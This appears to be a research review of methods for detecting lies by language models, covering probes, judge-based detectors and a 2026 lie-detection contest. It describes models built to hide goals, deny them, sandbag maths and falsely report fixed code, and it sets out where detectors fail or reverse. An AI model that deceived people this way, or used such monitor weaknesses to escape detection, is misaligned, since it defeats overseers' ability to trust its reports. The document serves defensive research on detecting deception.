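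In a fairer test, the researchers generated examples of each kind of deception and used the probe meant for that kind. The matched probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8. Many of the probes gave similar scores, so the 16 labels probably correspond to fewer than 16 differences inside the model.

In one example, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The original probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on prompts about outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may flag true answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This explanation fits the compliance results from the role-play tests.

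More varied training prompts don't solve the problem by themselves. When Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on more varied prompts from the same line of research, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Developers can match a probe to a kind of deception only if they know which kind to expect.

### When a lie and the truth have the same words

The most direct test of belief compares replies with identical wording. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset in which models sometimes deny knowing an answer they have given elsewhere. For Llama-3.3-70B, the reply "I do not know the answer." is a lie in 78 cases and honest in 112.

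The researchers built a "knowledge direction" from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial after every question and took the difference between the average activations of the two groups. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. Directions based on honest and deceptive characters varied mainly with the wording of a denial. The lies and honest denials answered different questions, so even the successes could partly reflect differences between the questions.

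*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger results with much more training data. Its 163,016 transcripts mostly contain statements that can be judged true or false from the conversation or common knowledge. The researchers tested whether probes trained on these transcripts could also detect lies that the text doesn't reveal. Seven of their eight test models with hidden goals came from Cooney's study. They removed the models' reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

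The main probe, a small transformer that reads many tokens and six layers, had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.997 on five of the eight models. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models with a gender belief and 0.63 on the one that fails at maths.

The eighth model, which the researchers trained themselves, secretly promotes a fictional company to business customers but behaves normally with free users. It denies this goal to both groups, but the denial is a lie only when made to business customers. With a threshold set to flag 2% of honest answers, the probe caught 94% of the lies to business customers and flagged 2% of the matching denials to free users. The question alone can't explain this result, because both groups asked about the same goal. The type of customer alone can't explain it either, because the probe did not flag honest denials of other goals to business customers.

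In a direct comparison on the seven models from Cooney's study, the new probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 and DYL had 0.75. The studies used different questions and different honest answers, and Cooney's figure also covers models based on the older Qwen version. Simpler, single-layer probes trained on the new data had medians of 0.74 to 0.86 at the four deeper layers tested, so the more complex design accounts for part of the gain.

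Detecting these lies may not have required reading activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying a lie after the follow-up question. This score had a median AUROC of 0.91 across the eight models, the same as the probe's. The result supports using an internal signal, but doesn't show that a probe is better than the model's word probabilities.

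The failure on maths shows how hard it is to settle what a model believes. The model's written reasoning included a statement that it was trained to underperform, but Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that it may not have believed this when answering the question. They point out that a more elaborate method of reading activations also did worst on this model, and that the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, but if written reasoning counts as proof of belief only when a probe succeeds, no result could show that the probe had missed a belief.

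#### Few lies caught at strict thresholds

With the threshold set to flag 2% of honest answers, the median share of hidden-goal lies caught was only 40%. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.02 = 20. If one denial in a hundred were a lie, a flag would raise the probability of a lie from 1% to about 17%. The absence of a flag would lower it only to 0.6%, so it is weak evidence that the model is honest.

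Other studies found similar limits. Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors at strict thresholds, and none caught half the lies when set to flag 1% of honest answers. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false positive rate but only 18.9% at 1%. The probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed records of Gemini's work, so it couldn't measure what Gemini believed.

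### How much access a lie detector needs

Probes require access to activations, which companies may not want to give outside auditors. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what this access adds. They trained small neural networks to detect lies by four models instructed to deceive. The networks first received only the question and reply, then a summary of the reply's log-probabilities, and then one layer of activations after another, starting with the layer nearest the output.

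That first layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Adding one layer also helped as much as adding a great deal of data.

| Labelled transcripts | Access | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | No activations | 0.90 |
| 100 | One layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | One layer | 0.98 |

Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma. Mistral also gained from deeper layers. The comparison probably overstates how much activations would add to a good judge, because the text-only detectors received little more than compressed word counts of the question and reply.

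The gains also shrank on unfamiliar lies. Detectors that used all the layers and the most training data had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. When models chose wrong answers to avoid helping a user who seemed dangerous, adding activations made detection worse than using log-probabilities alone. For detectors that used activations, more training examples of the original kind of lie also tended to lower scores on new kinds. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors may have learned signs of the instruction to deceive, which is absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor with access to activations would therefore still need labelled examples of the kind of lie under investigation.

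## A lie-detection contest: a judge's knowledge with a probe added

An auditor rarely knows in advance which kind of lie a model will tell, and detectors trained on one kind often fail on another. In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest to build lie detectors without seeing the data that would decide the final ranking. Cadenza Labs, a research group that studies lie detection, organised the contest with the National Deep Inference Fabric, which gives researchers remote access to the internals of large open models. According to Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, the organisers mainly wanted to know how much access to a model's internals adds to what can be learned from reading its output and questioning it.

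EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, led the contest for most of the month and published a detailed account of its entry. Its detector relied mainly on a judge's knowledge. Adding internal signals helped a little, but most of the improvement probably didn't come from a probe.

### The rules

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, where its belief is whatever it says consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. The conversation can also establish a belief. For example, a model that has just seen its tests fail counts as lying if it writes "I fixed the code, it runs now". This way of measuring belief has the weaknesses already described for role-play.

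The definition doesn't require an intent to mislead, and EleutherAI objects to this. In one example, a model writes that Ankara is in Turkey and that it will now give a deceptive answer, then writes that Ankara is in Luxembourg. The reply counts as a lie under the definition, although it could hardly fool anyone.

The target models were Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, with 27 to 120 billion parameters, and fine-tuned versions that lie in different styles. One gives hydrogen's atomic number as 2, and another calls Somalia "a delicious type of pasta".

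The contest had two tracks. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, ask the target model further questions and use a smaller judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the white-box track, it could also use the target model's activations and output probabilities. Detectors in both tracks had 30 minutes to score a dataset of 400 replies. They had no internet access, so the only outside evidence was what the judge had learned in training.

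During the contest, teams could submit a detector every 30 minutes and see its score on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. The final ranking used other datasets, which the teams never saw.

### How EleutherAI's detector works

The black-box version runs the judge four times on each reply:

1. The software hides the target model's reply, and the judge answers the user's question from its own knowledge.
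2. The judge reads the reply and rewrites it as a numbered list of factual statements, without hedging or emphasis and without assessing them.
3. The judge decides whether the reply is "(A) honest" or "(B) deceptive", using its own knowledge to check the claims.
4. The judge makes the same decision with the two options in the opposite order.

Because the judge answers the question before it sees the reply, a persuasive falsehood can't influence that answer. Repeating the last step corrects for a judge's preference for one position. A tendency to choose the first option, for example, raises the deception score in one run and lowers it in the other, so combining the two scores largely cancels it.

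The judge's instructions define a reply as deceptive if "ANY single claim is confidently stated yet false". This condition tests whether a claim is true, not whether the model believes it, so a reply that confidently repeats an honest error would count as deceptive. The instructions also cover misleading replies and denials of knowledge.

The white-box version adds two internal signals. To produce the first, the target model reads its own conversation as if auditing another model and answers whether the final reply was accurate and honest. The detector compares the probabilities the model assigns to "no" and "yes", and gives this self-assessment the same weight as the judge's score.

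The second signal is a linear probe, which the detector uses only if the conversation includes tool use, such as running code, and the judge finds no factual claim to check. To build the probe for each model family, EleutherAI took cases where the model had been told to lie and subtracted its average activations when it stayed honest from its average activations when it lied.

### What the internal signals added

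The table shows AUROCs on the validation sets. The mean probe averages activations over the reply, and the follow-up probe uses activations from after a question about whether the reply was deceptive. The third probe appears to be the Did-You-Lie probe that Cooney and colleagues introduced.

| Detector | Iris: Nemotron | Iris: Qwen | Iris: Gemma | Notus: Nemotron | Notus: Qwen | Notus: Gemma | Mean |
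|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.611 | 0.526 | 0.530 | 0.758 |
| Mean probe | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.812 | 0.548 | 0.617 | 0.464 | 0.644 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.479 | 0.989 | 0.753 | 0.507 | 0.480 | 0.583 | 0.632 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.491 | 0.854 | 0.338 | 0.507 | 0.495 | 0.705 | 0.565 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.976 | 0.967 | 0.956 | 0.923 | 0.872 | 0.859 | 0.926 |
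| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.871 | 0.945 |

The baseline judge was already close to perfect on Iris, so nearly all of the black-box detector's gain came from Notus, where the average rose from 0.56 to 0.88. Splitting the judge's work into separate steps helped far more than access to the target model's internals, which added 0.02 to the overall mean.

About half of that 0.02 came from Qwen's replies in Notus. On Nemotron's replies in Notus, the white-box version scored lower, at 0.905 instead of 0.923. If each of the six columns covers 400 replies, half of them lies, scores in this range have a standard error of about 0.014, so the drop and most of the gains are uncertain.

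The internal signals made more difference to the detector's yes-or-no verdicts. Mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.890. For Nemotron on Notus, it rose from 0.762 to 0.850 even though the ranking got worse, so part of the benefit may have come from a better-placed threshold. Developers can also get a better threshold by adjusting the black-box detector on labelled examples.

A stronger judge might have helped as much. In the first week, the team yy reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 without using the model's internals, while EleutherAI's score at the time was 0.71. The organisers later disqualified yy's entry because its judge was more capable than the rules allowed. Anthropic also reports that larger prompted models were generally better at detecting lies, though not at every step up in size. In some of its tests, these larger models often beat detectors fine-tuned for the task.

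#### Which signal deserves the credit

EleutherAI doesn't report a score for the judge and self-assessment without the probe, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gain came from the probe. But the self-assessment affected every reply, while the probe affected only conversations that met both of its conditions. EleutherAI also found that Qwen judged its own conversations very well, and that the same approach did not work well for Gemma or Nemotron. This fits the large gain for Qwen on Notus.

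The self-assessment is an internal signal, but it requires only output probabilities, not activations. Such probabilities also helped Goyal and colleagues, whose lie detectors' average AUROC rose from 0.863 to 0.904 when the detectors received a reply's log-probabilities along with its text.

How a detector obtains the self-assessment may matter. The contest's self-evaluation baseline averaged only 0.513. Its AUROC and balanced accuracy are almost equal in most columns, which suggests it used yes-or-no answers rather than probabilities.

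Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* reads layer 23 of the judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, while the judge processes the end of the conversation. Like the probes that read another model's text, it can measure only how the judge interprets the reply, so a high score in the white-box track isn't necessarily evidence about the target model's internals.

SAIN, the team that overtook EleutherAI on the last day, scored about 0.95 in the black-box track and 0.97 in the white-box track, again a gap of about 0.02. Its detector used a fine-tuned model and needed only one pass per reply.

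### Detecting a false "I don't know"

A judge that only checks facts should not be able to assess the reply "I don't know", because the reply states no fact about the world. EleutherAI tested whether judges could still tell false denials of knowledge from true ones.

The researchers asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each. They kept 60 that it answered correctly every time and 60 that it got wrong every time, and paired all 120 with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was false for the questions Gemma had answered correctly and true for the others. Gemma didn't write these replies, so the test measures whether a judge can estimate what Gemma knows, not whether the judge can recognise how Gemma behaves when it lies.

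Three judges from different model families scored AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. With 120 replies, the standard error is about 0.05, so all three did better than chance, but the differences between them could be noise.

The judges seem to have used their own knowledge as a stand-in for Gemma's. When EleutherAI removed the reply and asked Qwen 3.5 9B whether it knew the answer, its response predicted Gemma's knowledge about as well as the judges had. Whether Qwen could answer correctly was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among questions matched on the judge's own knowledge, the judges' ability to separate true from false denials was indistinguishable from chance.

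This works because models learn from much of the same text. Overall, a model didn't know the answer about 23% of the time, but when one model didn't know it, the other didn't either about 96% of the time.

A correct answer from Qwen is probably stronger evidence than a failure. If Qwen's score was either right or wrong, its AUROC is the average of the rate at which it answered questions Gemma knew and the rate at which it failed on questions Gemma failed on. If Qwen failed on 96% of the questions Gemma failed on, it must have answered about 68% of those Gemma knew, since (0.96 + 0.68) / 2 = 0.82. A correct answer from Qwen would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.68/0.04 = 17 in favour of a false denial. A failure would have a ratio of 0.32/0.96, or one third, which is weaker evidence against a false denial because a small judge also fails on many questions that a larger model can answer.

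Judges may also pick up on how a model writes. EleutherAI noticed that models often deny a true statement immediately but hedge for longer before asserting something false. This evidence is anecdotal, and writing style can't explain the result of the test with 120 denials because the replies were identical.

#### When the judge's knowledge is a poor guide

The judge's knowledge can't help with facts that only the target model has, such as a hidden goal or an assumption about the user. In a control test, EleutherAI used denials about the model itself, which can't be checked against outside facts, and the judges did no better than chance.

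Developers can also remove a fact from the target model through fine-tuning, or leave it out of the training data. The judge would still know the fact and would wrongly treat the target's honest "I don't know" as a lie. The opposite mistake, accepting a lie as honest, becomes more likely as the target model gets more capable, because it knows more that the judge doesn't. EleutherAI says it is unclear how a weaker judge could work well in such cases.

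The trivia test was also relatively easy, because it left out every question Gemma got right only some of the time. Al Zami and colleagues point to a harder case in Liars' Bench, the older benchmark the contest built on. Judges did best overall there but failed to detect models that denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions.

Activations did somewhat better on these denials. Among replies with identical wording, Al Zami's knowledge direction scored 0.79 for Llama and 0.84 for Mistral. But the best 2.5% of random directions scored at least 0.73 and 0.76 on the same replies, which means much of the separation can be achieved without a special knowledge signal.

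### Shared knowledge and shared mistakes

Two models that have learned many of the same facts probably also share some false beliefs. The table shows how this affects a judge that flags every claim it considers false.

| Situation | Judge's verdict | Is it right about truth? | Is it right about lying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the fact but states a falsehood, and the judge knows the fact too | Deceptive | Yes | Yes |
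| The model states a false belief, and the judge knows better | Deceptive | Yes | No |
| The model states a false belief that the judge shares | Honest | No | Yes |
| The model knows the fact but states a falsehood that the judge believes | Honest | No | No |

In the third row, a mistake shared by the judge and the target model makes the judge better at detecting lies and worse at checking facts. A judge with exactly the target model's knowledge would be an excellent lie detector but couldn't correct any of the model's honest errors. A judge with more knowledge would catch those errors but, following EleutherAI's instructions, would call them deceptive.

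We can't tell from the contest how often this happens without a count of the honest errors in its datasets. Most of the lies that EleutherAI lists from the development data are falsehoods about things a 9-billion-parameter judge is likely to know, such as the claim that Panama City is a country. For such data, checking whether a statement is true is also a good way to detect lies. But one listed lie, that Louis Pasteur developed pasteurization in 1864 to process wine, matches the usual history. Either the label is wrong or something else in the conversation made the statement a lie, and a judge that only checked the fact would not flag it.

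EleutherAI connects its results to earlier research on similarity between models. It cites Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who studied "algorithmic monoculture", where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. It also cites Goel and others (2025), whose work suggests that similar structures in different model families can affect how well one AI system oversees another.

The overlap varies by task. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.25 between the errors in different models' written verdicts. EleutherAI's figures suggest that models' gaps in knowledge overlap much more, but its test involved recalling trivia. Failing to recall a fact is different from accepting a false claim, and several models are likely to lack the same obscure facts.

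Correlated errors also limit what the self-assessment can add. If the judge and the target model share a false belief, both will rate the claim as true, and averaging their scores counts the same mistake twice. This doesn't matter for finding lies, because the model was honest, but it gives false reassurance when the aim is to check the claim. Neither the judge nor the target model can correct the mistake without new evidence.

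### Probes that rank lies backwards

EleutherAI trained more than ten linear probes during the contest. They often did well on the development data but fell to or below chance on the validation sets. Afterwards, the researchers tested five of the probes on their own collection of 28 datasets, with 6,168 replies covering factual lies, secrets, hidden traits, deliberate underperformance and other forms of deception. Each probe did very well on some datasets but scored significantly below chance on at least one.

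A probe's ranking can also reverse when the target model changes. In the contest's baselines, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.854 on Qwen's replies in Iris and 0.338 on Gemma's.

Changing the layer can also reverse a probe. Al Zami and colleagues compared two probes for Llama-3.3-70B, both trained on statements produced under instructions to be honest or deceptive.

| Lies | Probe at layer 20 | Probe at layer 40 |
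|---|---|---|
| Denying knowledge of hazardous subjects | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Concealing insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |

An auditor who tested only one kind of lie would choose a layer that fails on the other. Even the probe that scored 0.94 caught none of the 139 false denials when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary replies.

One explanation is that a probe learns a property that correlates with lying in its training data but with honesty elsewhere, as von Klinski and colleagues found for compliance with instructions. EleutherAI similarly suggests that the probes detect real signals whose meaning changes with the context.

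#### Why the probe has two conditions

Adding a reversed probe lowers the AUROC of a combined score more than adding random noise does. Suppose a judge has an AUROC of 0.90 and a probe has an AUROC of 0.70, their errors are independent, and their scores follow bell curves of equal width. Under the earlier formula for combining two scores, their equal-weight average has an AUROC of 0.90, no better than the judge alone. If the probe reverses on a new dataset and its AUROC drops to 0.30, the AUROC of the average falls to 0.70.

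EleutherAI therefore restricted the probe to conversations where the judge had little other evidence. The judge's knowledge of the world helps little when an AI agent reports on its work without making a checkable factual claim. In other conversations, the detector ignores the probe, so a reversal can't spoil a good verdict. Unlike a cascade that starts with a probe, this form of routing starts with the judge and uses the probe to cover some of its gaps.

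The conditions limit the harm from the probe's errors, but they don't make the probe reliable where the detector uses it. EleutherAI trained it only on cases where the model had been told to lie, so it couldn't succeed just by recognising the instruction. But in those cases the lies followed the instruction and the honest replies disobeyed it, so the probe could have learned to detect compliance. If an agent disobeys its instructions by concealing a failed test, such a probe might rate its report as honest.

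EleutherAI suggests using several narrow probes instead. One might detect a very short reply, another a factual error, and a third a change of mind partway through the conversation. The probes' results could determine which detector examines the reply next, and a judge could learn when each one is informative. The researchers haven't tested this design.

### Results on the hidden datasets

The final white-box ranking used ten hidden datasets. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the winner scored the target model's own judgement of its conversation, the same kind of signal that EleutherAI had added to its judge. This suggests that self-assessment was the more valuable of EleutherAI's two internal signals.

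Al Zami and colleagues also ran their own detectors on eight of the ten datasets and compared them with the 30 published entries. The table gives average AUROCs over those eight datasets and the rank each detector would have had.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Top contest entry | 0.868 | 1 |
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.784 | 5 |
| Direction from honest and deceptive characters | 0.705 | 11 |
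| The same direction combined with the knowledge direction | 0.657 | 16 |

Fifth place is a good result for an ordinary probe that wasn't trained on the contest's lies. The comparison isn't exact, because the activations that contest entries received for the Qwen models may have come from the versions without fine-tuning. The probe's lead over chance also needs careful interpretation, because some random directions did about as well. On the dataset of invented citations, the probe scored 0.862, but the best 2.5% of random directions scored at least 0.859. The probe beat this top-2.5% cutoff by less than 0.01 on three of the eight datasets and fell below it on two. Lies and honest replies in these datasets probably differ in many ways unrelated to honesty, which would help explain the random directions' high scores.

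The amount of text a detector reads also mattered. The researchers followed the contest's sample code and left out the target models' written reasoning. When they included it, the average for the direction based on characters rose from 0.705 to 0.799, enough for third place.

Reversals also appeared here, with the combined detector in the last row scoring 0.189 on Echoblast, a fine-tuned model, and 0.408 on the invented citations. This detector gives equal weight to two internal signals, the knowledge direction and the character direction, and its average was worse than that of the character direction alone.

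The hardest of the eight datasets came from Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which players bluff about their secret roles. A judge can't tell from general knowledge which role a player has, so it must rely on what happens in the game. The best white-box entry scored 0.61, and the ordinary probe scored 0.505, about the same as guessing.
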